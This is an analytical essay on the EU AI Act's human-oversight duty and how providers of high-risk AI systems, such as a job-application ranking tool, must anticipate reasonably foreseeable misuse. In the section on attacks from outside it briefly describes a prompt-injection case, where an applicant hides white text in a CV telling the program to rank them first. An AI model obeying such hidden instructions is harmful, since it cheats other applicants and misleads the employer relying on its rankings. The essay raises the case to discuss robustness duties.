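# Reasonably foreseeable misuse as a design requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems

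## The legal duty and its background

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty covers both the maker's intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which roughly means wrong uses that the maker can anticipate.

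A recruitment tool shows why the second part matters. Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applications. In the manual, the company instructs recruiters to treat the ranking as one aid among several and to read every application themselves. A customer with 4,000 applications for thirty posts automatically rejects everyone ranked below the top 200, and nobody opens the other 3,800 applications. This breaks the company's instructions, but anyone familiar with busy recruitment offices could have predicted it, and the rejected applicants have lost the human review that should have protected them from the program's errors. Article 14 makes the software company partly responsible for preventing this.

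### Who has duties, and for which systems

The European Commission publishes the Act online article by article. The definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, separate two parties. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. In the example the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A recruiter whom the employer puts in charge of watching the tool is the overseer. (The Act's own phrase is the clumsier "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".)

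An AI system can be high-risk because of product law or because of its use. The product route covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas that include education, employment, credit, policing and border control. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A provider can take some Annex III systems out of the high-risk class by showing that they pose no significant risk. Systems that profile people can never be exempted this way, and a program that scores applicants on their personal histories almost certainly profiles them.

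### What Article 14 requires

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. Under the basic duty in paragraph 1, the provider must design and develop the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot offer it as a substitute for a sound system.

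Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build a measure into the system before sale, where technically feasible, specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the hiring tool, a built-in measure would be a screen that will not release a rejection until someone has opened the application. An instruction that a second recruiter check a weekly sample of rejected applications would be a measure for the employer. In both cases the provider has to identify the measure, so simply advising customers to "ensure appropriate supervision" is not enough.

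Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
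- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The employer's automatic rule defeats most of this list because no one looks at the individual case, which leaves a stop button of little use.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that sets how many people must check a result. The rule does not apply to uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

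Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Once that article applies, an employer who automates rejections contrary to those instructions will be in breach of it, but this breach does not remove the provider's duty under Article 14.

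### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The duty depends largely on two definitions in Article 3. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, statements and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is use that departs from this purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

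A careless provider's sales material can count against it. If the manual forbids automatic rejection but the brochure promises that recruiters will never again have to read a weak application, the provider will struggle to call automatic rejection a misuse, because it begins to look like the intended purpose. Misuse also doesn't require bad faith, since a recruiter clearing a backlog may mean well. The Act sets no threshold for how probable behaviour must be to count as reasonably foreseeable, which leaves many hard cases.

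Reasonably foreseeable misuse appears in three of the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life, and to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge under such misuse. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer about known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to risks. Article 14 requires human oversight to address the same misuse, so the provider must also equip someone to deal with it.

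The European Commission's *Article 9* probably requires providers to address the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as evaluate them, though its drafting leaves some doubt. The step that calls for risk management measures refers only to risks under point (a), which covers only use for the intended purpose, while misuse appears in point (b). Read literally, this would let a provider evaluate the risks of misuse and then leave them alone. That reading is hard to sustain because paragraph 5 requires the elimination or reduction of risks under paragraph 2 as a whole, and Article 14 explicitly names foreseeable misuse. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is also written on the basis that providers will implement measures against foreseeable misuse. It adds that those measures should not require specific additional training for the system, though it encourages providers to consider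 such training.

### An idea from product safety

"Intended purpose" comes from EU product safety law, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) pointed out, and it fits awkwardly with general-purpose systems that have no single aim. Foreseeable misuse also comes from product safety law. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 defined it as use not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers had to consider such misuse both when designing the machine and when writing the manual.

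ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of international safety standards, contains almost the same definition. Its 2014 edition notes that predictable behaviour includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to document foreseeable misuse near the start of the risk analysis. Its 2019 edition states that misuse may be deliberate or accidental, and that the user may be a trained professional. The last point is relevant to human oversight because the recruiters, radiologists and border guards who oversee AI systems are professionals.

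The AI Act changed the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse that it inherited from the machinery rules. Those rules defined misuse as use outside the instructions. The Act defines it as use outside the intended purpose, which depends on the provider's sales brochures as well as its instructions. The Act also added interaction with other systems, so the definition covers a customer's own software that feeds an AI system's rankings straight into an email program.

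Older product safety regimes require manufacturers to design for foreseeable misuse, even when they forbid it, because a prohibition offers limited protection. A press operator on piece rates, for example, will be tempted to tie back a guard that slows the work, whatever the manual says. The manufacturer should therefore first remove the hazard by design, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings for the residual risk that these measures leave. Article 9 of the AI Act follows roughly the same order. It puts design first, "as far as technically feasible", then mitigation and control measures, along with information and, where appropriate, training for deployers.

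Limiting the provider's duties to the intended purpose would also create a bad incentive. The provider writes the statement of that purpose itself, so each use it prohibited in the manual would reduce its duties, and the easiest way to comply would be to prohibit more uses. The people harmed by misuse have usually never seen the manual. A rejected job applicant, for example, had no part in the agreement between the software company and the employer.

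Article 9 of the Act covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, and it requires the residual risk to be acceptable, not zero. These limits partly answer providers' fair objection that they are being held responsible for rules their customers chose to break. The maker of the hiring tool must show that it considered whether recruiters might automate rejections and did what it reasonably could to reduce that risk, but it does not have to guarantee that no recruiter ever will.

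### What applies in December 2026

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Parliament and the Council signed that law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through Annex I. According to the preamble, the delay was due to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

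Even after the relevant date, a system already on the market comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a ranking tool first sold in November 2027, with no Article 14 duty, as long as the tool's design does not change significantly.

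The amendment left Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged but rewrote parts of Article 25, which deals with responsibility along the supply chain. When another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be changed in that way.

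Other amendments affect where Article 14 applies without changing its wording. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, for products whose own safety law gives equal or better protection. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, even though the concept of foreseeable misuse owes much to machinery law. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

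Reasonably foreseeable misuse already has legal force in one part of the Act. Since 2 December 2026, a new prohibition has covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to some systems that their providers never meant for this purpose. Where such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, the provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards that take foreseeable misuse into account. No authority has enforced Article 14, which covers human oversight, so evidence about enforcement has to come from older safety regimes, such as those for vehicles and medical devices.

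### Harmonised standards

Article 14 is written in general terms, so it gives a provider limited help in working out what effective oversight means for a particular ranking screen. The EU usually addresses this with a harmonised standard. The European Commission requests one from the European standards organisations, here CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI drafts it. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

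Once a standard is cited, the law presumes that a system complying with it meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Following the standard remains voluntary, and a provider may demonstrate compliance by other means. But the presumption is useful enough that many providers will probably treat the standard as mandatory.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed two deadlines. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it then extended to August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures from October 2025. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip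 its formal vote after a favourable public enquiry, with comments from that enquiry held over to the next version. The two bodies hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, was the first standard published in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, through a Commission decision in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a provider organises itself, so it does not give a hiring tool a presumption of conformity with Article 9 or Article 14.

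The standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) were still drafts in 2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives 11 November 2026 as the closing date of the public enquiry on the first, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October for the second. A provider now designing a system for sale after December 2027 has only drafts to work from, and the final text may differ.

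In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that private bodies were drafting potentially far-reaching AI standards without enough transparency. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. It still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, made this request public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Access also costs money, as DIN charges at least 105.20 euros for the draft standard on human oversight.

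### Laws outside the EU

Other jurisdictions require human oversight or warnings about misuse, but they do not necessarily link the two as Article 14 does. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI to manage risks, protect users, keep documentation and arrange for human management and supervision. The list of duties that took effect does not tie that supervision to foreseeable misuse. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, came closer to Article 14. It required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers a statement of reasonably foreseeable uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses, and to explain how a person should monitor the system. These are mainly duties to inform, whereas Article 14 also requires a suitable design. Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so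 the 2024 text may not match the duties in force today.

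## Telling intended use, foreseeable misuse and unforeseeable misuse apart

A provider can turn the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act into questions to ask about any use of its system:

1. Does the use fall within the intended purpose, in light of all the material the provider has produced about the system? If so, it is intended use.
2. If not, could it result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems? If so, it is foreseeable misuse, and human oversight must address it.
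3. If the answer to both questions is no, the misuse is unforeseeable, and Article 14 does not require the provider to design for it.

Providers' duties are heaviest for intended use, because they must choose their data and test the system's accuracy with that purpose in mind. For foreseeable misuse, they must assess the risks, warn the deployer and equip the overseer. Unforeseeable misuse requires even less work, so providers have an incentive to put doubtful uses in the least demanding category they can.

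### Reading the intended purpose

Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, places foreseeable misuse "by definition" outside the intended purpose, so no use can be both. The guidelines mainly explain which systems are high-risk, but the same paragraph confirms that the intended purpose also matters when assessing whether a system meets the requirements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

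In applying the definition, the Commission looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as manuals and advertising. A sentence in the terms of service that excludes a use will not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote it. (For general-purpose systems, this can bring high-risk uses into the intended purpose.)

Some uses appear nowhere in the provider's material. For instance, an employer might train new recruiters by having them rank old applications and compare their results with the program's. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), product safety guidance that CEN and CENELEC approved for people who write standards, has a category for such uses called "other expected use", which is neither intended use nor misuse. The AI Act has no such category, so a harmless use that the manual never mentions is technically misuse.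 This adds little work for the provider, since a harmless use needs only a short risk assessment.

### Whose foresight counts

Article 3 does not specify whether foreseeability depends on what the particular provider knows or on what a competent provider of the same kind of system would foresee. The word "reasonably" suggests the latter. If only actual knowledge counted, a provider whose engineers had never watched a recruiter at work could truthfully say it had not expected automatic rejection of candidates, and would have fewer duties as a result.

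Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), also favours the objective standard, under which misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable provider ought to predict it, given current knowledge of human behaviour and of the setting where people will use the system. The provider therefore has to find out about that setting.

A provider's actual knowledge still matters if it knows more than its competitors. Article 13, on instructions for use, refers to "known or foreseeable" circumstances. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, also refers to "known and reasonably foreseeable misuse" in its explanation of the new ban on sexual material. A provider whose help desk has received reports of a strange use cannot defend itself by showing that nobody else would have guessed it.

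Small companies probably have to anticipate misuse as thoroughly as large ones. The Omnibus lets small companies scale their quality management to their size, but they must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires. A three-person company selling a hiring tool can keep simpler records than a large one, but it still needs to know how recruiters behave.

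### What makes behaviour predictable

Recital 65 describes foreseeable misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour", considered in the context of the particular system's characteristics and use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into questions for providers of recruitment systems, repeats this wording and asks providers to list the misuse scenarios they have identified. The particular system matters because its design affects how people behave. If a ranking tool has a button that rejects applicants in bulk, its provider should expect recruiters to press it. If the tool shows only the top twenty applicants on the first page, the provider should expect recruiters to ignore the second.

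*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* treats past use of the same or a similar product, information about accidents, and knowledge of common human behaviour as evidence. It also considers whether users are professionals or members of the public. A note in prEN 18228, the draft risk management standard from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, extends foreseeable behaviour to "all types of relevant users". For the hiring tool, these would include a temporary worker in their first week as well as the experienced recruiter the provider probably had in mind.

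The Act's wording is less clear about how likely the misuse must be. Article 3 covers use that "may result" from reasonably foreseeable behaviour. Recital 65 sounds stricter, because it covers uses that one may reasonably expect to result from such behaviour. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, so a cautious provider would follow Article 3's broader wording.

Under that wording, a misuse can be rare and still foreseeable. An overseer is unlikely to fall asleep on any particular night shift, but across a hundred sites over a year, somebody will. The draft standard treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A provider can therefore assign a lower risk to a misuse because it is rare, but rarity alone is not a reason to leave it out of the analysis.

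Misuse can also arise from interaction with other systems. An employer might connect the ranking tool to an AI agent that schedules interviews, and the agent might invite the top ten applicants before any recruiter has looked at the list. A provider that sells its tool with an interface for connecting other software would have difficulty arguing that this was unforeseeable.

### The use and the resulting harm

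Under the definition in Article 3, the behaviour that leads to the misuse must be foreseeable. The definition does not mention harm, which becomes relevant later, in the risk assessment under Article 9. The draft standard also separates these tasks, with one clause on identifying foreseeable misuse and later clauses on identifying hazards and estimating risks.

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool expects some employers to automate rejections but does not realise that the tool gives low scores to people who took time off to care for a relative. Automatic rejection is still foreseeable misuse, even though the provider missed one of its effects. A provider must include predictable misuse in its analysis even if it has not yet identified anyone the misuse would harm.

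The provider's responsibility for the harm itself is more limited. Recital 65 refers to "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", so the provider should answer for harms that a competent investigation would have found. The low scores for carers are an example, because a test on past applications might well have revealed them. Human oversight is especially useful for harms that such an investigation would miss. A recruiter who reads some of the rejected applications may notice a pattern that nobody thought to test for.

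### Deliberate misuse

People often misuse a system on purpose. A recruiter who skips the reading may know that the manual forbids it but mean no harm, whereas a manager who uses the tool to screen out everyone over fifty knows that this is illegal. Older product safety guidance treats these two people differently. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* limits foreseeable misuse to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour in good faith, which would include the recruiter. It classes the manager's conduct as abuse, which manufacturers can generally ignore outside fields such as security. (Medical device standards have a similar category called "abnormal use".)

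The 2021 guidance's exclusion of unlawful use should not be carried over to the AI Act. Recital 65 of the Act refers to "readily predictable" behaviour without the word "lawful", and Article 3 contains no exception for bad faith. The draft standard's note that foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional" is weaker evidence, because the 2021 guidance also accepts that foreseeable misuse can be intentional and still excludes unlawful use.

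The Digital Omnibus strengthens the case for the broader reading. Under its ban on sexual material, the foreseeable misuse that some providers must guard against is mostly deliberate and often criminal, and the preamble explicitly includes attempts to get around the safeguards. Article 3 defines foreseeable misuse for the whole Act, so it would be odd if the term covered crimes when used in Article 5, which contains the ban, but not when used in Article 14.

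The Commission had already taken a similar view of the Act's original prohibitions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reported that providers should not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to be used for a prohibited purpose, should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and should exclude prohibited practices in their terms. The Commission evidently thought that an illegal use could be foreseeable to a provider.

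Excluding deliberate abuse from foreseeable misuse would also let providers ignore it, and nobody would then have to plan for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not require deployers to anticipate new malicious uses of autonomous agents, and that their main duty concerning misuse is to follow the instructions. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* counts malicious use among the critical risks that a good AI law should cover.

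Deliberate misuse counts only if it is reasonably foreseeable, and some of it will be too elaborate to qualify. The preamble to the Omnibus includes circumvention "without significant technical modification", which would cover a user who types a misleading request but probably not one who extracts the model and retrains it. This limit applies to the ban on sexual material, and no authority has extended it to Article 14. It would be a sensible starting point for high-risk systems too, because a provider can do much more about what people type into its product than about what they do with an extracted model.

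### Attacks from outside

Some people interfere with a system without being its users. A job applicant might add white text that a recruiter can't see to a CV, instructing the program to rank the applicant first. Such interference falls mainly under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article also covers attacks such as corrupting training data. In the abuse cases above, by contrast, a person with proper access uses the system for a bad purpose.

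Teichmann calls cyberattacks a form of foreseeable misuse by third parties but elsewhere says hacking goes beyond the foreseeable misuse of typical users. It seems better to treat the manipulated CV as an attack, because the applicant never operates the tool. A thief who logs in with a recruiter's password and uses the tool to search applicants' files does operate it, so both articles may apply. In either case, the provider can't leave the problem entirely to its security team, because Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to notice when the system behaves strangely.

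### Four cases

Foreseeable misuse includes convenient shortcuts that the manual forbids. The hiring tool, for example, will not release a rejection until someone has opened the application, so a recruiter might click through 200 applications in ten minutes without reading any. This is outside the intended purpose because the manual requires recruiters to read each application. It is also easy to predict, since clicking takes a second and reading takes several minutes. The manual's prohibition is no defence, and may even show that the provider foresaw the problem. Leaving the prohibition out would gain the provider little, because the standard is objective and a competent provider would have foreseen the shortcut anyway.

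Use on an excluded group can be harder to classify. Suppose a doctor uses a system that looks for fractures in X-rays on a twelve-year-old, although its instructions limit it to adults. Teichmann gives the use of a medical system on patients outside its intended scope as an example of what a provider may have to anticipate. But *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) stresses that providers are not responsible for "arbitrary out-of-distribution uses", meaning uses on cases unlike those the system was built for.

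These positions are compatible if the provider looks at where the system will operate. An emergency department that treats adults and children with the same equipment will sooner or later put a child's X-ray through the system, so the provider should plan for that. It doesn't need to plan for an archaeologist who borrows the system to examine a mummy. Use on an excluded group is foreseeable if that group is likely to turn up where people use the system. A lack of testing on that group increases the risk but doesn't make the use less foreseeable.

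Suppose a gang advertises fake jobs and uses the ranking tool to pick out applicants who would make good targets for identity theft. Whether this is foreseeable depends partly on how the provider sells the tool. The provider should consider fraudulent customers if anyone with a credit card can subscribe within five minutes, but the scheme is much harder to predict if the provider sells only to large employers after several meetings.

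Even if the scheme is foreseeable, human oversight by the deployer would do little to stop it, because the gang is the deployer and would appoint one of its own members as overseer. The provider would need its own controls, such as checks on new customers. Oversight is more likely to stop the manager who screens out older applicants, because an honest colleague in charge of oversight could spot the pattern and intervene.

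In the last case, the provider learns from support requests, two years after the first sale, that several employers have been running their own employees' CVs through the hiring tool to choose whom to make redundant. Perhaps no competent provider would have predicted this at the time of sale. If so, the provider did not breach its duties by failing to plan for it.

Once the provider learns of the practice, however, it can no longer call it unforeseeable. Article 9 requires risk management to take in data from post-market monitoring, so the provider has to assess the new misuse and consider what the overseer needs to deal with it. Competitors may have to do the same if the practice becomes public, because experience with similar products counts as evidence. The range of foreseeable misuse therefore tends to grow as an industry gets older, although some misuses will become less of a concern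 when a redesign makes them impossible.

### The problem of hindsight

Providers can object that "reasonably" gives them too little guidance before a sale and gives authorities too much freedom after an accident. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly notes that the Act's risk criteria are often abstract and leave part of the concrete assessment to the provider or deployer. Authorities will often examine a misuse only after it has hurt someone, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Once newspapers have reported the redundancy case, for example, almost everyone will think that a tool for ranking job applicants was bound to be used for ranking employees.

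A nervous provider might list every misuse it can imagine. This could give the provider formal protection but make human oversight worse, because an overseer who receives 300 warnings will probably remember none of them.

Teichmann offers a reply from risk-regulation theory, which studies how the law should deal with uncertain dangers. Part of the reply is that reasonableness is a familiar standard. Courts in negligence cases already decide whether a careful person would have foreseen a harm, and the AI Act applies a similar test before any harm has occurred. This shows that the standard is workable, but it doesn't remove the problem of hindsight, because those courts also know that the accident happened.

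The link to the state of the art, meaning what competent practitioners currently know and do, is more helpful. An authority can check, for example, whether other makers of hiring tools had already guarded against the same misuse, rather than rely only on its own sense of what was obvious. The draft standard defines the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. A provider that overlooked a misuse described in a single laboratory study would therefore have a reasonable defence, at least until others confirmed the finding.

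Teichmann also relies on proportionality, reading the Act in line with the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. On this view, it matters less if an authority draws the boundary of foreseeable misuse too widely, because a remote misuse with minor consequences would call for only modest measures. The Act does not use this formula, though. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", so a provider that rejects an effective safeguard purely because of its cost is taking a legal risk.

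A provider can also protect itself by keeping a dated record of the misuses it considered, including those it dismissed and why. An authority may disagree with the reasons, but it will have to address what the provider knew at the time. The kinds of evidence in the older product safety guidance are useful here because many of them are dated, so an investigator can check whether an accident report or a complaint about a similar product existed before the sale. This is fairer than asking whether the misuse seems obvious now.

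Official guidance could reduce the uncertainty, and Teichmann suggests that it include a method for deciding what is reasonably foreseeable. The European Commission has said it will issue further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Even good guidance will help least with the first product of its kind, because its provider has no accident reports or competitors to learn from.

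## How a provider identifies foreseeable misuses and estimates their risks

A provider has to identify which foreseeable misuses are likely for its own system and estimate how much harm each could do. Article 9 of the AI Act requires both as part of the provider's risk management system.

### The steps in Article 9

Article 9 describes a cycle that continues throughout the system's life. The provider identifies and analyses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates and evaluates them, and adopts measures against them. It also evaluates any further risks found through post-market monitoring, in which it collects and reviews experience with the system after sale.

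The Act doesn't define these steps. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) borrows definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, because the guide's process is very similar to the Act's. Identifying risks means systematically using the available information to find hazards (potential sources of harm). Estimating a risk means working out the probability and severity of the harm. Evaluating it means deciding whether it is acceptable. The paper analyses the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act kept these steps.

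If a risk is unacceptable, the provider reduces it and estimates what remains. On Schuett's reading, the provider repeats this until the residual risk is acceptable, and has to stop development if no measure can make it acceptable. Article 9 doesn't state the duty to stop, but it follows from the requirement that the residual risk be acceptable. Schuett considers two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before deployment. For the hiring tool, the early round could use sketches of the screens, when removing a button that rejects applicants in bulk takes almost no work.

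In later rounds, the provider has to look for new misuses as well as update the old estimates, because safeguards change how people behave. Without the bulk button, some recruiters will open each application for a second and reject it anyway.

### A gap in the wording

The mismatch between points (a) and (b) of Article 9 affects the search for misuses as well as the measures against them. Point (a) requires a provider to identify risks only for the system's intended purpose, but point (b) requires it to estimate and evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse too. Read literally, the European Commission's consolidated text requires a provider to estimate the risks of misuses that it was not required to identify.

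The drafting history probably explains this. As Schuett records, point (a) of the 2021 proposal covered all known and foreseeable risks, with no reference to the intended purpose. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to restrict point (a) to the intended purpose and delete point (b), which mentioned misuse. It also proposed a new sentence limiting the article to risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. The final Act contains the narrower point (a) and the Council's new sentence, but also keeps point (b). The legislators apparently decided to keep misuse in the article without adjusting the identification step to match.

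The gap makes little practical difference, because point (b) requires providers to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and they can't do that without first identifying the misuses. Schuett had already concluded from the proposal that providers must identify likely users, intended uses and foreseeable misuses at the start of the process. Recital 65 supports this, since it describes what a provider should cover "in identifying the reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider that skipped this step could cite point (a) in its defence, but it would lack the risk estimate that point (b) requires.

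The rules on testing have a similar gap. The provider must test the system against predefined measures and thresholds that suit the intended purpose. However, testing must also ensure that the system meets the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 14. The provider therefore needs evidence that the hiring tool ranks applicants accurately when recruiters follow the manual and that an overseer can still intervene effectively when they don't.

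### The procedure in the draft standard

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, avoids the gap by putting misuse near the start. In DIN's published contents list, risk analysis begins with the intended purpose, followed by foreseeable misuse, the system's characteristics, and then hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. The provider estimates the risks only after these steps, and then moves on to evaluation, testing and risk control.

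The hiring tool can illustrate these steps:

1. **Intended purpose.** The tool ranks applications for recruiters who will read all of them. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification ask providers to describe a system's functions and uses without ambiguity. This also helps with misuse, because a provider that is vague about the purpose can't tell what falls outside it.
2. **Foreseeable misuse.** Recruiters automatically reject everyone below a cut-off.
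3. **Characteristics related to risk.** The tool gives each applicant a single score, shows twenty names per page and penalises gaps in employment.
4. **Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations.** The hazard is a misleadingly low score for someone who took time off to care for a relative. A risk scenario is presumably the chain of events that follows, in which the score falls below the cut-off and the employer's software sends a rejection. In safety standards generally, a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to a hazard. Here, it is a good application that nobody will open.
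5. **Estimation.** The provider works out how often this will happen and how badly it will affect the applicant.

An annex to the draft has a table of examples that connect hazards, scenarios, situations and harms in this way.

The procedure may still change. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The draft quality management standard, EN 18286, failed to win enough votes at its own enquiry and drew 1,288 comments.

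Until the risk management standard, prEN 18228, is final, providers can use older international ones. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) relies on several, including ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO 31000 on general risk management. These give no presumption of conformity, and ISO 31000 can mislead a provider because it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A company could easily read this as its own objectives, such as avoiding lawsuits, but the scope of prEN 18228 excludes the management of risks faced by organisations. A risk assessment for the hiring tool should focus mainly on risks to applicants.

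### Ways of finding misuses

The Act does not prescribe a method for finding misuses. Schuett suggests existing techniques such as lists of known risk types, incident databases and scenario analysis. A provider will usually need several methods, since each can miss some misuses.

The provider can start with a quick analysis of the overseer's tasks and incentives, listing each step of the work, how long it takes and what someone would gain by skipping it. If a recruiter needs three minutes to read an application, 4,000 applications take 200 hours. If the employer allows only 40 hours, most applications will almost certainly go unread. The provider can do this calculation before writing any code. But this kind of analysis tends to miss misunderstandings, such as a recruiter who thinks a score of 70 means a 70% chance of doing well in the job.

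Structured "what if" prompts can reveal some of these. The provider takes each function in turn and asks what would happen if someone used it too early, on the wrong people, with the wrong data or not at all. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* presents a much longer checklist, which researchers developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The checklist divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, on technical documentation, into 94 items with 488 questions. Developers answer with evidence such as test results, which compliance staff then assess. One question is about which languages the tool supports, which could easily lead a team to think of recruiters who upload CVs in languages it doesn't support.

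The usefulness of prompts still depends on the knowledge and imagination of the people answering them. The toolkit's developers leave empirical evaluation to future work, so it is unclear whether the toolkit helps teams find more misuses. They also warn that a provider building on another company's AI model may not get enough information from that company to answer some of the questions.

Observing recruiters at work can reveal shortcuts that the provider would not have imagined, including ones that recruiters don't regard as misuse. However, people tend to behave better when someone is watching, and a two-week trial may miss the busiest time of year. The Act allows providers to test systems in real-world conditions, but the draft standard defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose. A trial that follows this definition too closely, with freshly trained recruiters and plenty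 of time, will reveal little about misuse. Observing an understaffed office with a backlog would be more useful.

Incident records show what people have done with similar systems. Schuett would treat a risk as known if it appears in a public incident database or has received significant media attention, even if the provider never noticed. This is a good reason to search these records, but they contain only harms that somebody noticed and reported. A person whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects will usually receive the same email as other rejected applicants, so automatic rejection could be very common and still be almost absent from the databases.

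Adversarial testing is the most direct way to find deliberate misuse. The provider asks people to try to cause harm with the system, for example by screening out applicants over fifty without using an age filter. Skilled testers may find clever abuses but overlook careless misuse that involves no intent to defeat the system, such as a tired recruiter clicking "reject" all afternoon.

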